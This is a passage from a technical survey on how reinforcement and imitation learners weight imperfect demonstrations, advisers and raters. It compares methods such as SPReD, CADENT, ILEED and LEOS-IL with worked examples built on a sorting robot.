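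Later experiments ran into the same weakness. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every result was worse with a Q-filter than with a smoothly declining weight, and the paper suggests the critic's early mistakes as one cause. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that switching demonstrations on and off also tends to make the training updates oscillate. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin, so that the learner drops a demonstration only when its own action looks clearly better. With a 10% margin, the learner would still copy a demonstrated action valued at 9.5 when its own is valued at 10. The margin protects good demonstrations from small errors in the critic's estimates, but it stays the same size however much the critic has been trained.

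### A smooth weight from ten critics

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, combine value disagreement with ensemble disagreement. Their method, SPReD, trains ten critics. Each critic estimates the value of the demonstrator's action and of the actor's action, which gives two sets of ten numbers. One version, SPReD-P, replaces the yes-or-no filter with the probability that the demonstrator's action is better:

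$$p_P = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar Q_d - \bar Q_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\pi^2}}\right)$$

Bars denote averages over the ten critics, σ denotes a standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability. If the averages are 6 for the demonstrator's action and 4 for the actor's, with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the weight is Φ(2/5), or 0.66. If the critics agree more closely and the standard deviations fall to 0.6 and 0.8, the weight rises to 0.98. If the demonstrator's action were worse by 2 instead, the two weights would be 0.34 and 0.02.

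The other version, SPReD-E, depends on the size of the advantage:

$$p_E = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; e^{A/\beta} - 1\right)\right)$$

A is the difference between the two averages, and β grows with the spread of the critics' estimates. The weight is 0.49 when A = 2 and β = 5, and zero whenever A is negative.

As the critics' estimates spread further apart, SPReD-P's weight approaches 0.5 and SPReD-E's approaches zero. An untrained learner therefore gives demonstrations partial trust under SPReD-P and almost none under SPReD-E. Researchers have drawn similarly opposite rules from low training counts. Zhu and colleagues found that SPReD-P was more robust when demonstrations were few, while SPReD-E produced better final policies when they were plentiful or good. They recommend SPReD-E for most uses.

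The experiments covered eight simulated tasks with a robot arm or a robot hand, mostly with 100 demonstrations, and the agent received a reward only for reaching the goal. The table shows success rates after 1 million steps, or 10 million for stacking, averaged over five runs. The ensemble Q-filter also has ten critics but makes a yes-or-no decision from their average.

| Task | Q-filter | Ensemble Q-filter | SPReD-E |
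|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 79% | 88% | 98% |
| Slide a puck | 7% | 10% | 24% |
| Pick and place | 61% | 69% | 89% |
| Stack two blocks | 5% | 14% | 92% |
| Stack three blocks | 5% | 4% | 38% |
| Rotate a block in the hand | 76% | 86% | 83% |
| Rotate an egg | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Rotate a pen | 21% | 26% | 29% |

Zhu and colleagues highlight a fourteenfold gain in stacking two blocks over RLPD, which scored only 6%. The ensemble Q-filter is a better baseline for testing the smooth weight because it has the same number of critics. The gain over the Q-filter is still more than sixfold in that task, but small or absent in two of the three hand tasks.

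The experiments with bad demonstrations bear more directly on trust. One of them mixed a single expert run with 99 random runs. The Q-filter then did worse than learning with no demonstrations, while both versions of SPReD performed about as well as they had with better data.

SPReD-P's formula probably overstates the uncertainty about which action is better, because it adds the two variances as if the estimates were independent. A critic that overrates a state will tend to overrate both actions there, and that shared error cancels out when the two are compared. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 4, a correlation of 0.9 between the estimates would raise the correct weight from 0.66 to 0.86.

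A more serious limit is that the critics learn from the same moves, so they can all make the same error. If the robot has never put a heavy object in the right box, every critic has to estimate the value of doing so from other experience. Their estimates may differ, which would be a useful warning. But if the networks represent heavy and light objects similarly, all ten may agree on the low value they learned for putting light objects in that box.

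### Trusting values that have stopped changing

A learner can also look for signs of uncertainty in its own recent prediction errors, without training extra copies. CADENT, which Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026) designed, transfers knowledge from a teacher agent that has learned a related task. After each move, the student calculates its prediction error, δ, which is the quantity in brackets in the Q-learning rule. CADENT keeps a running average of the error's size, V, and turns it into the student's trust in its own estimate, ω:

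$$V \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,V + \eta\,|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(V - \theta)}}$$

The threshold θ separates small errors from large ones, k sets how sharply trust changes around it, and η sets how quickly old errors fade. The update to the Q-value then mixes the student's experience with the teacher's guidance, G:

$$\Delta Q = \omega\,\delta + (1-\omega)\,G$$

G contains a bonus for completing stages of the task in an order the teacher found valuable, and a term that raises or lowers the action's value depending on whether the teacher would choose it more or less often than the student. With θ = 1 and k = 4, a student puts 2% of the weight on its own experience when its average error is 2, and 88% when the error falls to 0.5.

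Alinejad and colleagues tested CADENT on two grid worlds, a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and a simulated warehouse robot. They report that it needed 40–60% fewer steps than the alternatives to reach the same performance. In one grid world, where the agent gathers wood and makes tools, CADENT was close to the best possible score by episode 600, while an unaided learner needed more than 900. When they fixed the trust at 0.5 in that task, the student learned quickly at first but ended with a worse policy. Adapting the trust therefore helped in that task, but they didn't run this comparison in the other three.

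A learner with small prediction errors can predict the results of what it does, but it may still be doing the wrong thing. Suppose a heavy object earns 2 in the left box and 10 in the right one, and the sorting robot tries the left box first and never explores. Its Q-value for the left box settles at 2, which is correct, and the prediction errors vanish. Its Q-value for the right box stays at zero, which is wrong, but this produces no errors because the robot never tries that box. CADENT's algorithm starts V at zero for every action, so with the settings above, the robot's trust in its estimate for the untried box is 98%.

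A teacher who recommends the right box cannot get this robot to switch to it. CADENT changes only the value of the action the robot has just taken, so the advice can lower the left box's value but not raise the right box's. If the guidance can shift a value by at most 1 before weighting, and we ignore the bonus for completed stages, the left box's value falls from 2 to about 1.98, and the robot goes on using that box forever.

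Exploration would expose the mistake, but the gate can then keep the robot from correcting it. Suppose the teacher wrongly recommends the left box and the robot tries the right one by chance. It earns 10 where it expected nothing, and this large error lowers its trust in its own experience. With η and the learning rate both at 0.1, the share of the update that comes from the robot's experience falls to 50% on the first try, 3% on the second and less than 0.2% on the third. The right box's value stalls at about 0.5, well below the left box's 2, because the robot now learns almost nothing from the rewards that would correct it. A higher threshold would avoid this, but to set it the designer has to know in advance how large a useful surprise might be.

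Random outcomes cause the opposite problem. If the weight sensor is broken, a drop into the left box earns 10 or −10 at random, so the robot's prediction errors stay near 10 even when its Q-value of zero is correct. CADENT would keep deferring to the teacher there, no matter how much experience the robot had.

### Knowing what the demonstrator would do

Some confidence scores measure how confidently a classifier predicts the demonstrator's action, not the learner's values or the quality of the advice. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (Wang and Taylor, 2017) presents CHAT, which trains a classifier to predict what the demonstrator would do in each state. The learner consults the classifier with a probability that shrinks over time. When it does, it takes the predicted action if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise takes a default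 or random action. When it doesn't consult the classifier, it acts on its own Q-values with some exploration.

High confidence here means that the learner can predict what the demonstrator would do. Low confidence may mean that the demonstrations cover few similar states, or that the demonstrator acted inconsistently in those states. A person who puts every heavy object in the wrong box is perfectly predictable, so CHAT would copy them with full confidence. LUNAA's consistency score can't detect such consistent mistakes either.

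In Wang and Taylor's own data, predictability had little to do with skill. They tested CHAT in Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two others. A novice demonstrator kept the ball for 7.45 seconds on average, only slightly better than random play, compared with 10.1 to 10.5 seconds for the other three sets of demonstrations. Yet a pair of decision trees trained to predict the demonstrators' passes did best on the novice, with 93% accuracy.

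With CHAT, the novice's demonstrations still raised the learner's initial score by 3.49, about as much as the 3.42 it gained from a competent player with a simple strategy. An older method that followed its decision trees regardless of confidence gained only 1.44 from the novice. Wang and Taylor attribute CHAT's result to its ignoring uncertain predictions. That would help if the novice's worst moves were also the least consistent, as random mistakes are. It would not filter out a consistent mistake, which the learner can overcome only through its own rewards as it consults the classifier less.

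### When demonstrators contradict each other

With several demonstrators, the learner can compare their recommendations before it has any values of its own. Suppose two independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, and there are eight actions. If both recommend the same action, it is 99% likely to be best under the log-odds rule. If they recommend different actions, each action has a 45% chance. With only one adviser, the learner would have given the recommended action an 80% chance, so disagreement is informative even though it doesn't show which adviser is wrong.

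When advisers contradict each other, CLUE, the Bayesian method that learned to rank seven advisers, follows their advice only if some action reaches a set probability of being best (0.25 in the tests with eight actions). Otherwise, the learner acts on its own. Love and colleagues compared CLUE with a learner that always followed advice and picked an adviser at random when several had spoken. That learner was faster than CLUE with a single adviser who was always right. When the adviser was always wrong, it never reached a good policy, while CLUE did about as well as an unaided learner.

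CLUE gives each adviser one reliability for all states, so it cannot use the patterns that contradictions often follow. *Two-level Q-learning* (Li, Wei and Kudenko, 2019) stores a separate trust value for each expert in each state and includes the learner as one of the experts. At each step, apart from some random exploration, the learner picks the expert with the highest trust value and takes the action that expert suggests. The result updates the action's ordinary Q-value, which then becomes the trust value of every expert who suggested that action. The learner's own trust value becomes its highest Q-value in the state.

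In one test, a maze had three regions, and each of three simulated experts knew the way through one region and moved at random in the others. In another, the agent had to collect flags of three colours, and each expert cared about only one colour. These experts gave conflicting advice because they had different goals, though each was right about how to reach its own. Two-level Q-learning beat both ordinary Q-learning and CHAT in both tasks and in the video game Pong, and in the maze and flag tasks it did better with each expert added. CHAT was at a disadvantage because it is not designed for several demonstrators and had to choose between conflicting suggestions by a weighted random draw.

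The trust values in this method are less independent of the learner than they look. An expert who always suggests the same action in a state has exactly the trust value of that action, so the expert can tie with the learner but never rank above it. Experts matter mainly while values are tied, as they all are at the start, and when the learner explores by picking a random expert instead of a random action. Experts gain no extra trust by agreeing, so a mistake isn't trusted more because three of them make it. But three experts who copy each other are still three of the experts the learner can pick at random. The paper suggests treating clusters of similar experts as one, which would help with this.

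Methods that do reward agreement depend on advisers making mistakes independently. Suppose that, in 15% of states, a misleading cue such as the colour of the boxes leads both of the earlier advisers to the same wrong action. In the remaining states, each is independently right 94% of the time, which keeps their overall accuracy at 80%. When the two agree, they are now right 83% of the time instead of 99%.

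As the number of advisers grows, unanimity eventually becomes weaker evidence that they are right. If ten advisers of this kind all recommend the same action, they are right only 76% of the time, less often than a single adviser. At least one of ten people working independently would usually make a mistake, so complete agreement suggests that they may be following the same cue. A majority vote does better, but it can be right at most 85% of the time, however many advisers there are.

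### Asking for help

A learner can also use uncertainty to decide when to ask for a demonstration, as Chernova and Veloso's agent does. It asks when the nearest demonstrated state is more than three times the usual distance away, or when its classifier is no more confident than it typically is when it makes mistakes. In a driving simulator, the agent stopped asking after 504 demonstrations but still spent 1.9% of its time in collisions. It was confident in those errors, so they triggered no requests. When the teacher could also correct mistakes after they happened, the agent needed 703 demonstrations and drove without collisions.

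Many later methods build on DAgger, which collects an expert's answers in the states the learner itself reaches. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains ten copies of the policy and lets the learner act in place of the expert only if it passes two checks. The "doubt" check requires the copies to choose similar actions, and the "discrepancy" check requires their average action to be close to the expert's.

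In a test with an inverted pendulum, the discrepancy check let the learner act in scattered states where it matched the expert by chance. In a simulated running task, the doubt check alone produced a better learner than the discrepancy check alone at the same level of risk. Menda and colleagues use doubt as a sign of danger, on the assumption that experts avoid dangerous states and so leave few examples of them. Both checks also rely on the expert's action being safe. The discrepancy check always counts a large difference against the learner, whereas the Q-filter can favour the learner because it learns from rewards.

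Ensemble disagreement can miss the moments when help matters most. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe a simulated drive in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. A human supervisor saw a need to step in, but the ensemble members' actions did not vary enough to trigger a request for help. Later, they varied enough to trigger a request on a curve the agent could already handle. Cai and colleagues instead train a network to predict where the agent's action would differ from the human's. They report a 40% improvement in the amount of human control needed and in learning efficiency over ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that ThriftyDAgger depends on accurate estimates of novelty and risk.

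A more recent approach looks for failure in the outside world. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) use a separate model to monitor the robot and estimate how much of the task it has completed. The robot asks for help when progress drops suddenly or stalls. This signal separated failed runs from successful ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each group) of at least 96% on each of four simulated tasks. That was higher than any of the five methods they compared it with, including ThriftyDAgger. But the progress model must be able to recognize success. If the task were to sort objects by weight, a model that couldn't detect weight might count a heavy object in the wrong box as a success.

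Deciding when to ask is a different problem from deciding how much to trust the answer. Suppose the sorting robot gets a reward of 10 for the right box and −10 for the wrong one, and has no idea which is right. Asking an adviser who is right 90% of the time raises its expected reward from 0 to 8. If the robot is already 95% sure, asking the same adviser adds nothing, because no answer should change its choice. Asking an adviser who guesses also adds nothing, however uncertain the robot is.

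The robot's uncertainty therefore helps it decide when to ask for help, but not how far to trust the answer. DAgger and its ensemble versions treat every answer as correct, so a robot that asked a colour-sorter about boxes would add each wrong answer to its training data at full weight. *Physical AI* points out, though, that developers can select and weight the records of human help after collecting them, whoever asked for the help, so the weighting can be separate from the requests.

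## Can demonstrations be weighted when there is no reward to test them?

Without rewards, a learner has to weight each demonstration using other evidence, such as who gave it or how closely it resembles the rest.

### How a weight changes the copied action

Suppose the sorting robot learns by weighted behavioural cloning, which multiplies each example's loss by a trust weight. Three people show it where to put a heavy object. Two correctly choose the right-hand box, and one chooses the left. If the policy can set its probabilities in this state freely, the loss is smallest when each action's probability equals its share of the total weight. With equal weights, the robot chooses the left-hand box a third of the time. Lowering the bad demonstration's weight to 0.1 while the others stay at 1 cuts that to about 5%, and lowering it to 0 cuts it to zero.

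If the policy outputs a position and is trained on squared error, cloning averages the demonstrations instead. Suppose two good demonstrations end 29 and 31 cm to the right of centre and one bad demonstration ends 30 cm to the left. With equal weights, the robot drops the object 10 cm to the right of centre, where there may be no box. Reducing the bad demonstration's weight to 0.1 moves the drop to about 27 cm right of centre, and reducing it to 0 moves the drop to 30 cm.

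Finding the weights is hard. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method that trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, weights each demonstrated action by the probability the policy gives it, and trains again on the weighted data. In the example with two boxes, repeating this raises the probability of the right-hand box from 2/3 to 4/5, then 8/9, and on towards 1. If two of the three people had wrongly chosen the left-hand box, the same steps would have led to that box. The method converges to the best policy only when most of the demonstrations are optimal.

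### Confidence scores for a few examples

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) propose that people score a small part of the data by the probability that each state–action pair came from an optimal policy. Scoring should be easier than demonstrating, since basketball fans can recognize good play without being able to produce it.

Wu and colleagues present two methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, that build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a discriminator network to distinguish the learner's state–action pairs from the demonstrators'. The learner practises in the environment and gets an artificial reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. The learner never sees a task reward, so it learns to behave badly if the demonstrations are poor.

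2IWIL corrects the data with Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\,p(s,a)$$

Here p is the distribution of all demonstrated pairs, p_opt is the distribution under the optimal policy, r is a pair's confidence score, and α is the average score. If α is 1/3, a pair with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3. 2IWIL trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then runs GAIL with these weights, so any prediction errors carry over into the imitation.

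IC-GAIL mixes the learner's own behaviour with the bad part of the demonstrations and trains the learner until the mixture matches the full set. It estimates the bad part without predicting scores, by weighting the scored pairs by 1 − r. If a third of the demonstrations are optimal, the learner's behaviour makes up a third of the mixture, and the match is exact only when the learner behaves optimally.

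Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on simulated locomotion tasks. A third of the data came from an optimal policy and the rest from two partly trained ones, and 20% of the pairs had scores. Both methods clearly outperformed plain GAIL and a version that used only the scored pairs. IC-GAIL came close to optimal in four tasks, though it learned more slowly than 2IWIL.

Adding random noise to the scores did little harm. But the scores came from a classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on the demonstration data, so the experiments didn't test human judgement. Random noise tends to average out, but a colour-sorter's scores would be wrong in a consistent way, and 2IWIL's classifier would learn the error.

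### Weights from the imitation itself

*Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that demonstration weights can be calculated without scores, using GAIL's discriminator and the learner's current policy. The paper's algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and training the policy, and it outperformed the methods it was compared with in simulated locomotion and Atari games.

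In a follow-up, *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) select the demonstrations that best match the learner as it improves. Early in training, the learner may most resemble the poor demonstrations, but the paper argues that adversarial training moves it towards the good ones.

The risk is circularity, because the weights depend on a discriminator and a policy that they also help to train. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues point out that the 2021 method needs an accurate discriminator early on, which adversarial training often fails to provide. They tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot for which an optimal policy scores about 6,800. When half the data were optimal, it scored 1,744 and plain GAIL scored 1,387, but when only a tenth were optimal, it scored 972 and plain GAIL scored 1,440. The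 scores varied widely, but the weighted method clearly remained far below the optimal score in both cases.

### Who gave which demonstration

A chess database records who played each game, even if it leaves out how good the players were. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this kind of information in a method called ILEED. It gives demonstrator i a skill level ρ in each state s:

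$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma(\langle f(s), \omega_i \rangle)$$

The vector f(s) describes how much each of several hidden skills matters in the state, and ω_i describes how good the demonstrator is at each skill. Their product is a single number, which the function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Skill then determines how often the demonstrator follows the best policy, π*, instead of choosing at random among k actions:

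$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{k}$$

If there are four actions and π* always takes the same one, a demonstrator with a skill of 0.6 takes that action 70% of the time. ILEED searches for the policy and skills that together make the recorded actions most probable. If every skill equals 1, this is ordinary cloning.

The formula contains no explicit weights, but it produces them. During training, each recorded action influences the policy in proportion to

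$$w = \frac{\rho\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\rho)/k}$$

where π is the learner's current estimate of the best policy. This is the probability that the demonstrator took the action by following the policy and not by chance. With four actions and a current estimate of 0.5, the action gets a weight of 0.95 if the demonstrator's skill is 0.9, and 0.18 if it is 0.1.

### When skill is recoverable

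Suppose demonstrators in some state choose among three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Perfect demonstrators would produce these proportions if the best policy chose the actions with those probabilities. Demonstrators with a skill of 0.7 would also produce them if the best policy always took the most common action. Data from this state alone cannot separate the two explanations, even with many demonstrators, because the learner can lower its estimate of everyone's skill by the same factor and compensate by making its estimate of the best policy more deterministic.

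When states share skills, a learner can work out how to weight demonstrations without a reward. In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, one state needs a skill we can call grasping, another needs aiming, and a third needs both. Demonstrator A is perfect in the grasping state, B is perfect in the aiming state, and both are perfect in the third. Each has a skill level of only 0.14 in the state that needs just the other's speciality.

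Now suppose the learner wrongly lowers A's skill in the grasping state to 0.7. If its estimate for the aiming state stays the same, the model implies a skill of about 0.28 for A in the state that needs both grasping and aiming. A would then take each of the three actions there at least 24% of the time. But A never takes one of those actions, so the lower estimate doesn't fit the demonstrations. ILEED recovers the correct 80% in the grasping state, while cloning averages A and B and gets 60%.

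Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is identifiable when such links between states rule out every false explanation. The proof assumes that the learner already knows which skills each state requires and that every demonstrator visits every state. More demonstrators make false explanations easier to rule out. In practice, ILEED has to learn the skills that states share, which Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult.

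The model also assumes that mistakes are random, so a demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time can look skilled. When two demonstrators always go left and one always goes right, the model fits best if it assigns high skill to the two and zero skill, equivalent to guessing, to the third. It can't represent a demonstrator who is reliably wrong, because skill can't fall below zero.

ILEED can learn from a small minority of good demonstrators when the others' mistakes are random. Beliaev and colleagues simulated one nearly perfect demonstrator and nine nearly random ones in a grid world with obstacles. ILEED scored 0.91 and cloning scored 0.18. Random mistakes are spread over all the actions, so the best action can remain the most common even when most demonstrators are useless.

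Another experiment tested state-dependent trust with three tasks in a row. Each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. Its score fell to 0.19 without state-dependent skill and to 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities.

The gains on human data were smaller. In a task where a robot arm puts a nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven sets of demonstrations, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of cloning. With all the demonstrations together, both succeeded 78% of the time. In chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players correctly, although its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. Letting the skill estimate vary by state did not improve the results in either case.

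### Estimating expertise before practice

Pan and colleagues assume that mistakes come from a shared suboptimal policy rather than occurring at random. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that a fraction α of each demonstrator's state–action pairs comes from the optimal policy and the rest from the suboptimal one. Both policies are the same for all demonstrators, but α varies.

The learner can use these differences in expertise to judge the data. Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, with expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1. Nine out of ten optimal pairs then come from the better demonstrator, and nine out of ten suboptimal pairs from the worse one. A network that learns to predict who supplied a pair therefore also learns to separate good pairs from bad. This would not work if everyone were equally skilled, because who supplied a pair would then be unrelated to its quality. LEOS-IL alternates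 between training this network and estimating each person's expertise as the share of their pairs that the network scores above 0.5.

However, the data fit equally well if the labels "good" and "bad" are swapped and the expertise levels become 0.1 and 0.9. An expert therefore checks the labels of five pairs, and LEOS-IL flips every label if most of the five are wrong. The learner starts practising only after this check, with the scores as its reward. While the learner practises, LEOS-IL keeps updating the scores and choosing which demonstrated pairs to treat as optimal.

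Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL with six simulated demonstrators on locomotion tasks. When expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error of the estimates was below 0.004 in every task. When all the demonstrators were weak, LEOS-IL ranked them correctly but made them look much better than they were:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expertise | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
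| Estimate, Ant | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Estimate, Walker2d | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Before practice, 43% to 79% of the pairs that LEOS-IL labelled optimal were optimal, depending on the task. Relabelling during practice raised that share to between 88% and nearly 100%. The resulting policy scored 5,932 on Ant, compared with 5,542 for GAIL trained on the optimal pairs alone. ILEED scored 1,377, slightly below cloning, probably in part because the mistakes weren't random.

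The correction depended on knowing what share of the pairs was optimal, which a real user often would not know. Pan and colleagues set LEOS-IL to treat the top 10% of pairs as optimal, which was the true share. With 20%, the score on Ant fell from 5,932 to 1,757, while with 5% it barely changed, so guessing too low is safer.

One check by the expert worked about as well as five in the tests, but a single check is riskier when the demonstrators are weak. On Walker2d, the initial labels were 86% accurate. If the expert is always right, checking one random pair would give the wrong result 14% of the time, while taking the majority of five checks would do so about 2% of the time.

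### Good parts of bad demonstrations

A person who fumbles while picking up a coffee pod may still put it in the machine perfectly. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a weight of 0 or 1 to each subtask instead of to the whole demonstration.

GiB first looks for demonstrations whose actions, path or endpoint are inconsistent with the majority. It divides every demonstration into subtasks and uses the consistent demonstrations to model what each subtask normally looks like. It then measures how far each subtask departs from that model, allowing for normal variation, and discards those that depart most, though someone has to choose how many.

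Five people without technical backgrounds supplied the flawed demonstrations for four simulated tasks, and an expert supplied a larger set. The average success rate was 65% with all the data, 71% after discarding the demonstrations known to be bad, and 73% with GiB. On a real robot, GiB completed a three-step task 70% of the time, compared with 45% for BED, an earlier method that discards whole demonstrations. For the robot test, two of the researchers imitated common mistakes because collecting bad demonstrations from lay users would have been unsafe.

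The robot result is hard to interpret because training only on the demonstrations known to be good gave 15%, the same as training on everything. If BED did better only because it removed mistakes, the known-good set should have done about as well. That set was tested in only 20 trials, and differences between training runs may also have affected the result.

GiB assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, but unusual behaviour isn't always bad. In one recording, the largest departure from normal came when the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, which was rare but useful. BED, which provides GiB's first stage, did accept two valid ways of lifting a pot and reject all the faulty demonstrations, although each valid way made up a third of the data. A good method that only one person used would be harder to protect from rejection.

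### Motions the robot cannot perform

A demonstration can be excellent for a person and useless for a robot with a different body. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, discount motions unlike anything the robot has done. Their method, EF-GAIfO, trains a network to reconstruct the robot's own movements from a compressed version. The network reconstructs unfamiliar movements poorly, so its error, e, determines the weight of a demonstrated movement:

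$$w = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{\tau_{\text{high}} - e}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}}\right)\right)$$

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, an error of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.75. In a simple test with feasible and infeasible speeds, the average weight rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 at the end for feasible movements, and from 0.02 to 0.14 for infeasible ones. Experience probably explains only part of these increases, because the thresholds also change on a schedule that admits more demonstrations over time.

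Takebayashi and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to walk to an object and pick it up, using human demonstrations that included movements too fast or steep for it. With their method, the real robot succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials, depending on where the object was. It succeeded in 10% to 30% with an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' weights, and in 10% to 20% with unweighted imitation. Each condition had ten trials.

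A feasible motion can still be a mistake. The sorting robot can drop a heavy object into the wrong box as easily as into the right one, so EF-GAIfO would give both demonstrations the same weight.

### One behaviour, many goals

These methods need assumptions because behaviour doesn't reveal what a person was trying to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

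Suppose someone always puts heavy objects in the left-hand box. They may want the objects there and be competent, or want them in the other box and be mistaken. Any goal can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, even if that planner ignores the goal and acts by habit. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

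Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may favour an absurd one. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and some absurd explanations contain little else. One says that the person wants nothing and acts by habit. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, so every action is a success. A realistic explanation would also have to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer than the absurd ones.

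Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. A person who is good at maximising a reward R behaves the same way as a planner that has the reward −R and is equally good at minimising it, and the two explanations are almost equally simple. (Preference models have a similar ambiguity when a rater might be reversing the answers.) An agent that picks the wrong goal could lose at least half as much reward as the worst possible policy would.

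Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs not drawn from the observations about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. The weighting methods also need such assumptions, even though they infer good behaviour rather than an explicit reward function.

| Method | What it assumes in place of a reward |
|---|---|
| Repeated cloning | Most demonstrations are optimal |
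| 2IWIL and IC-GAIL | The confidence scores are right on average |
| Learned adversarial weights | The discriminator becomes accurate early enough to identify good behaviour |
| ILEED | Mistakes are random, and states share skills |
| LEOS-IL | Demonstrators differ in expertise but share the same good and bad policies, and an expert can check a few pairs |
| GiB | Good demonstrations are in the majority and consistent with one another |
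| EF-GAIfO | Unfamiliar motions are infeasible, and feasible ones are worth copying |

### How much has to be assumed?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and ask which extra assumptions are enough. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

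Shah and colleagues tested both options in simulated grid worlds, with demonstrators who were shortsighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, and the learner used it to infer the rewards. For the option that assumes demonstrators are near-optimal, they first trained the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. Acting on the rewards inferred this way earned 86% of the maximum reward on average. The average was 90% when the rewards for some tasks were known, and 80% under the standard assumption that the demonstrator is noisily rational.

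Without the near-optimal starting point, the result fell to 3%. Yet when the demonstrator was optimal, this version predicted actions in new grid worlds with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. A learner can therefore predict people's actions well while learning almost nothing about what they want.

Near-optimality is a modest assumption for many tasks, but it would not hold for the colour-sorters' choice of box. These experiments also used a lot of trusted data, with known rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. LEOS-IL needs only a handful of checks because its model allows only two possibilities. The sorting robot could likewise learn where heavy objects go from one trusted example if it already knew that they all belong in the same box.

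## What happens when a reward model learns how far to trust each rater?

People who can't show a robot how to do a task can often say which of two attempts went better. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores each attempt, and the learner then practises with those scores as its rewards. Earlier methods, such as the sorting robot's, relied on checking advice against the reward the learner received. Here the reward itself comes from the raters, so the learner has to work out both the reward and the raters' reliability from the same data.

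### From comparisons to a reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), raters watched pairs of video-game clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one. With language models, raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

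The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a number for each player. To allow for raters of different quality, a reward model can give each rater k a separate rationality coefficient, α:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R), \qquad \Delta R = R(A) - R(B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

During training, each choice pushes the reward gap ΔR up or down. The size of the push is the gradient

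$$g = \alpha_k\,[\,\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R) - y\,]$$

where y is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if the rater picked B. A positive gradient lowers A's score relative to B's, and a negative one raises it. Suppose the model currently scores A higher than B by 2.

| α | Predicted chance of picking A | Gradient if the rater picks B | Gradient if the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.88 | −0.12 |
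| 0.25 | 62% | 0.16 | −0.09 |
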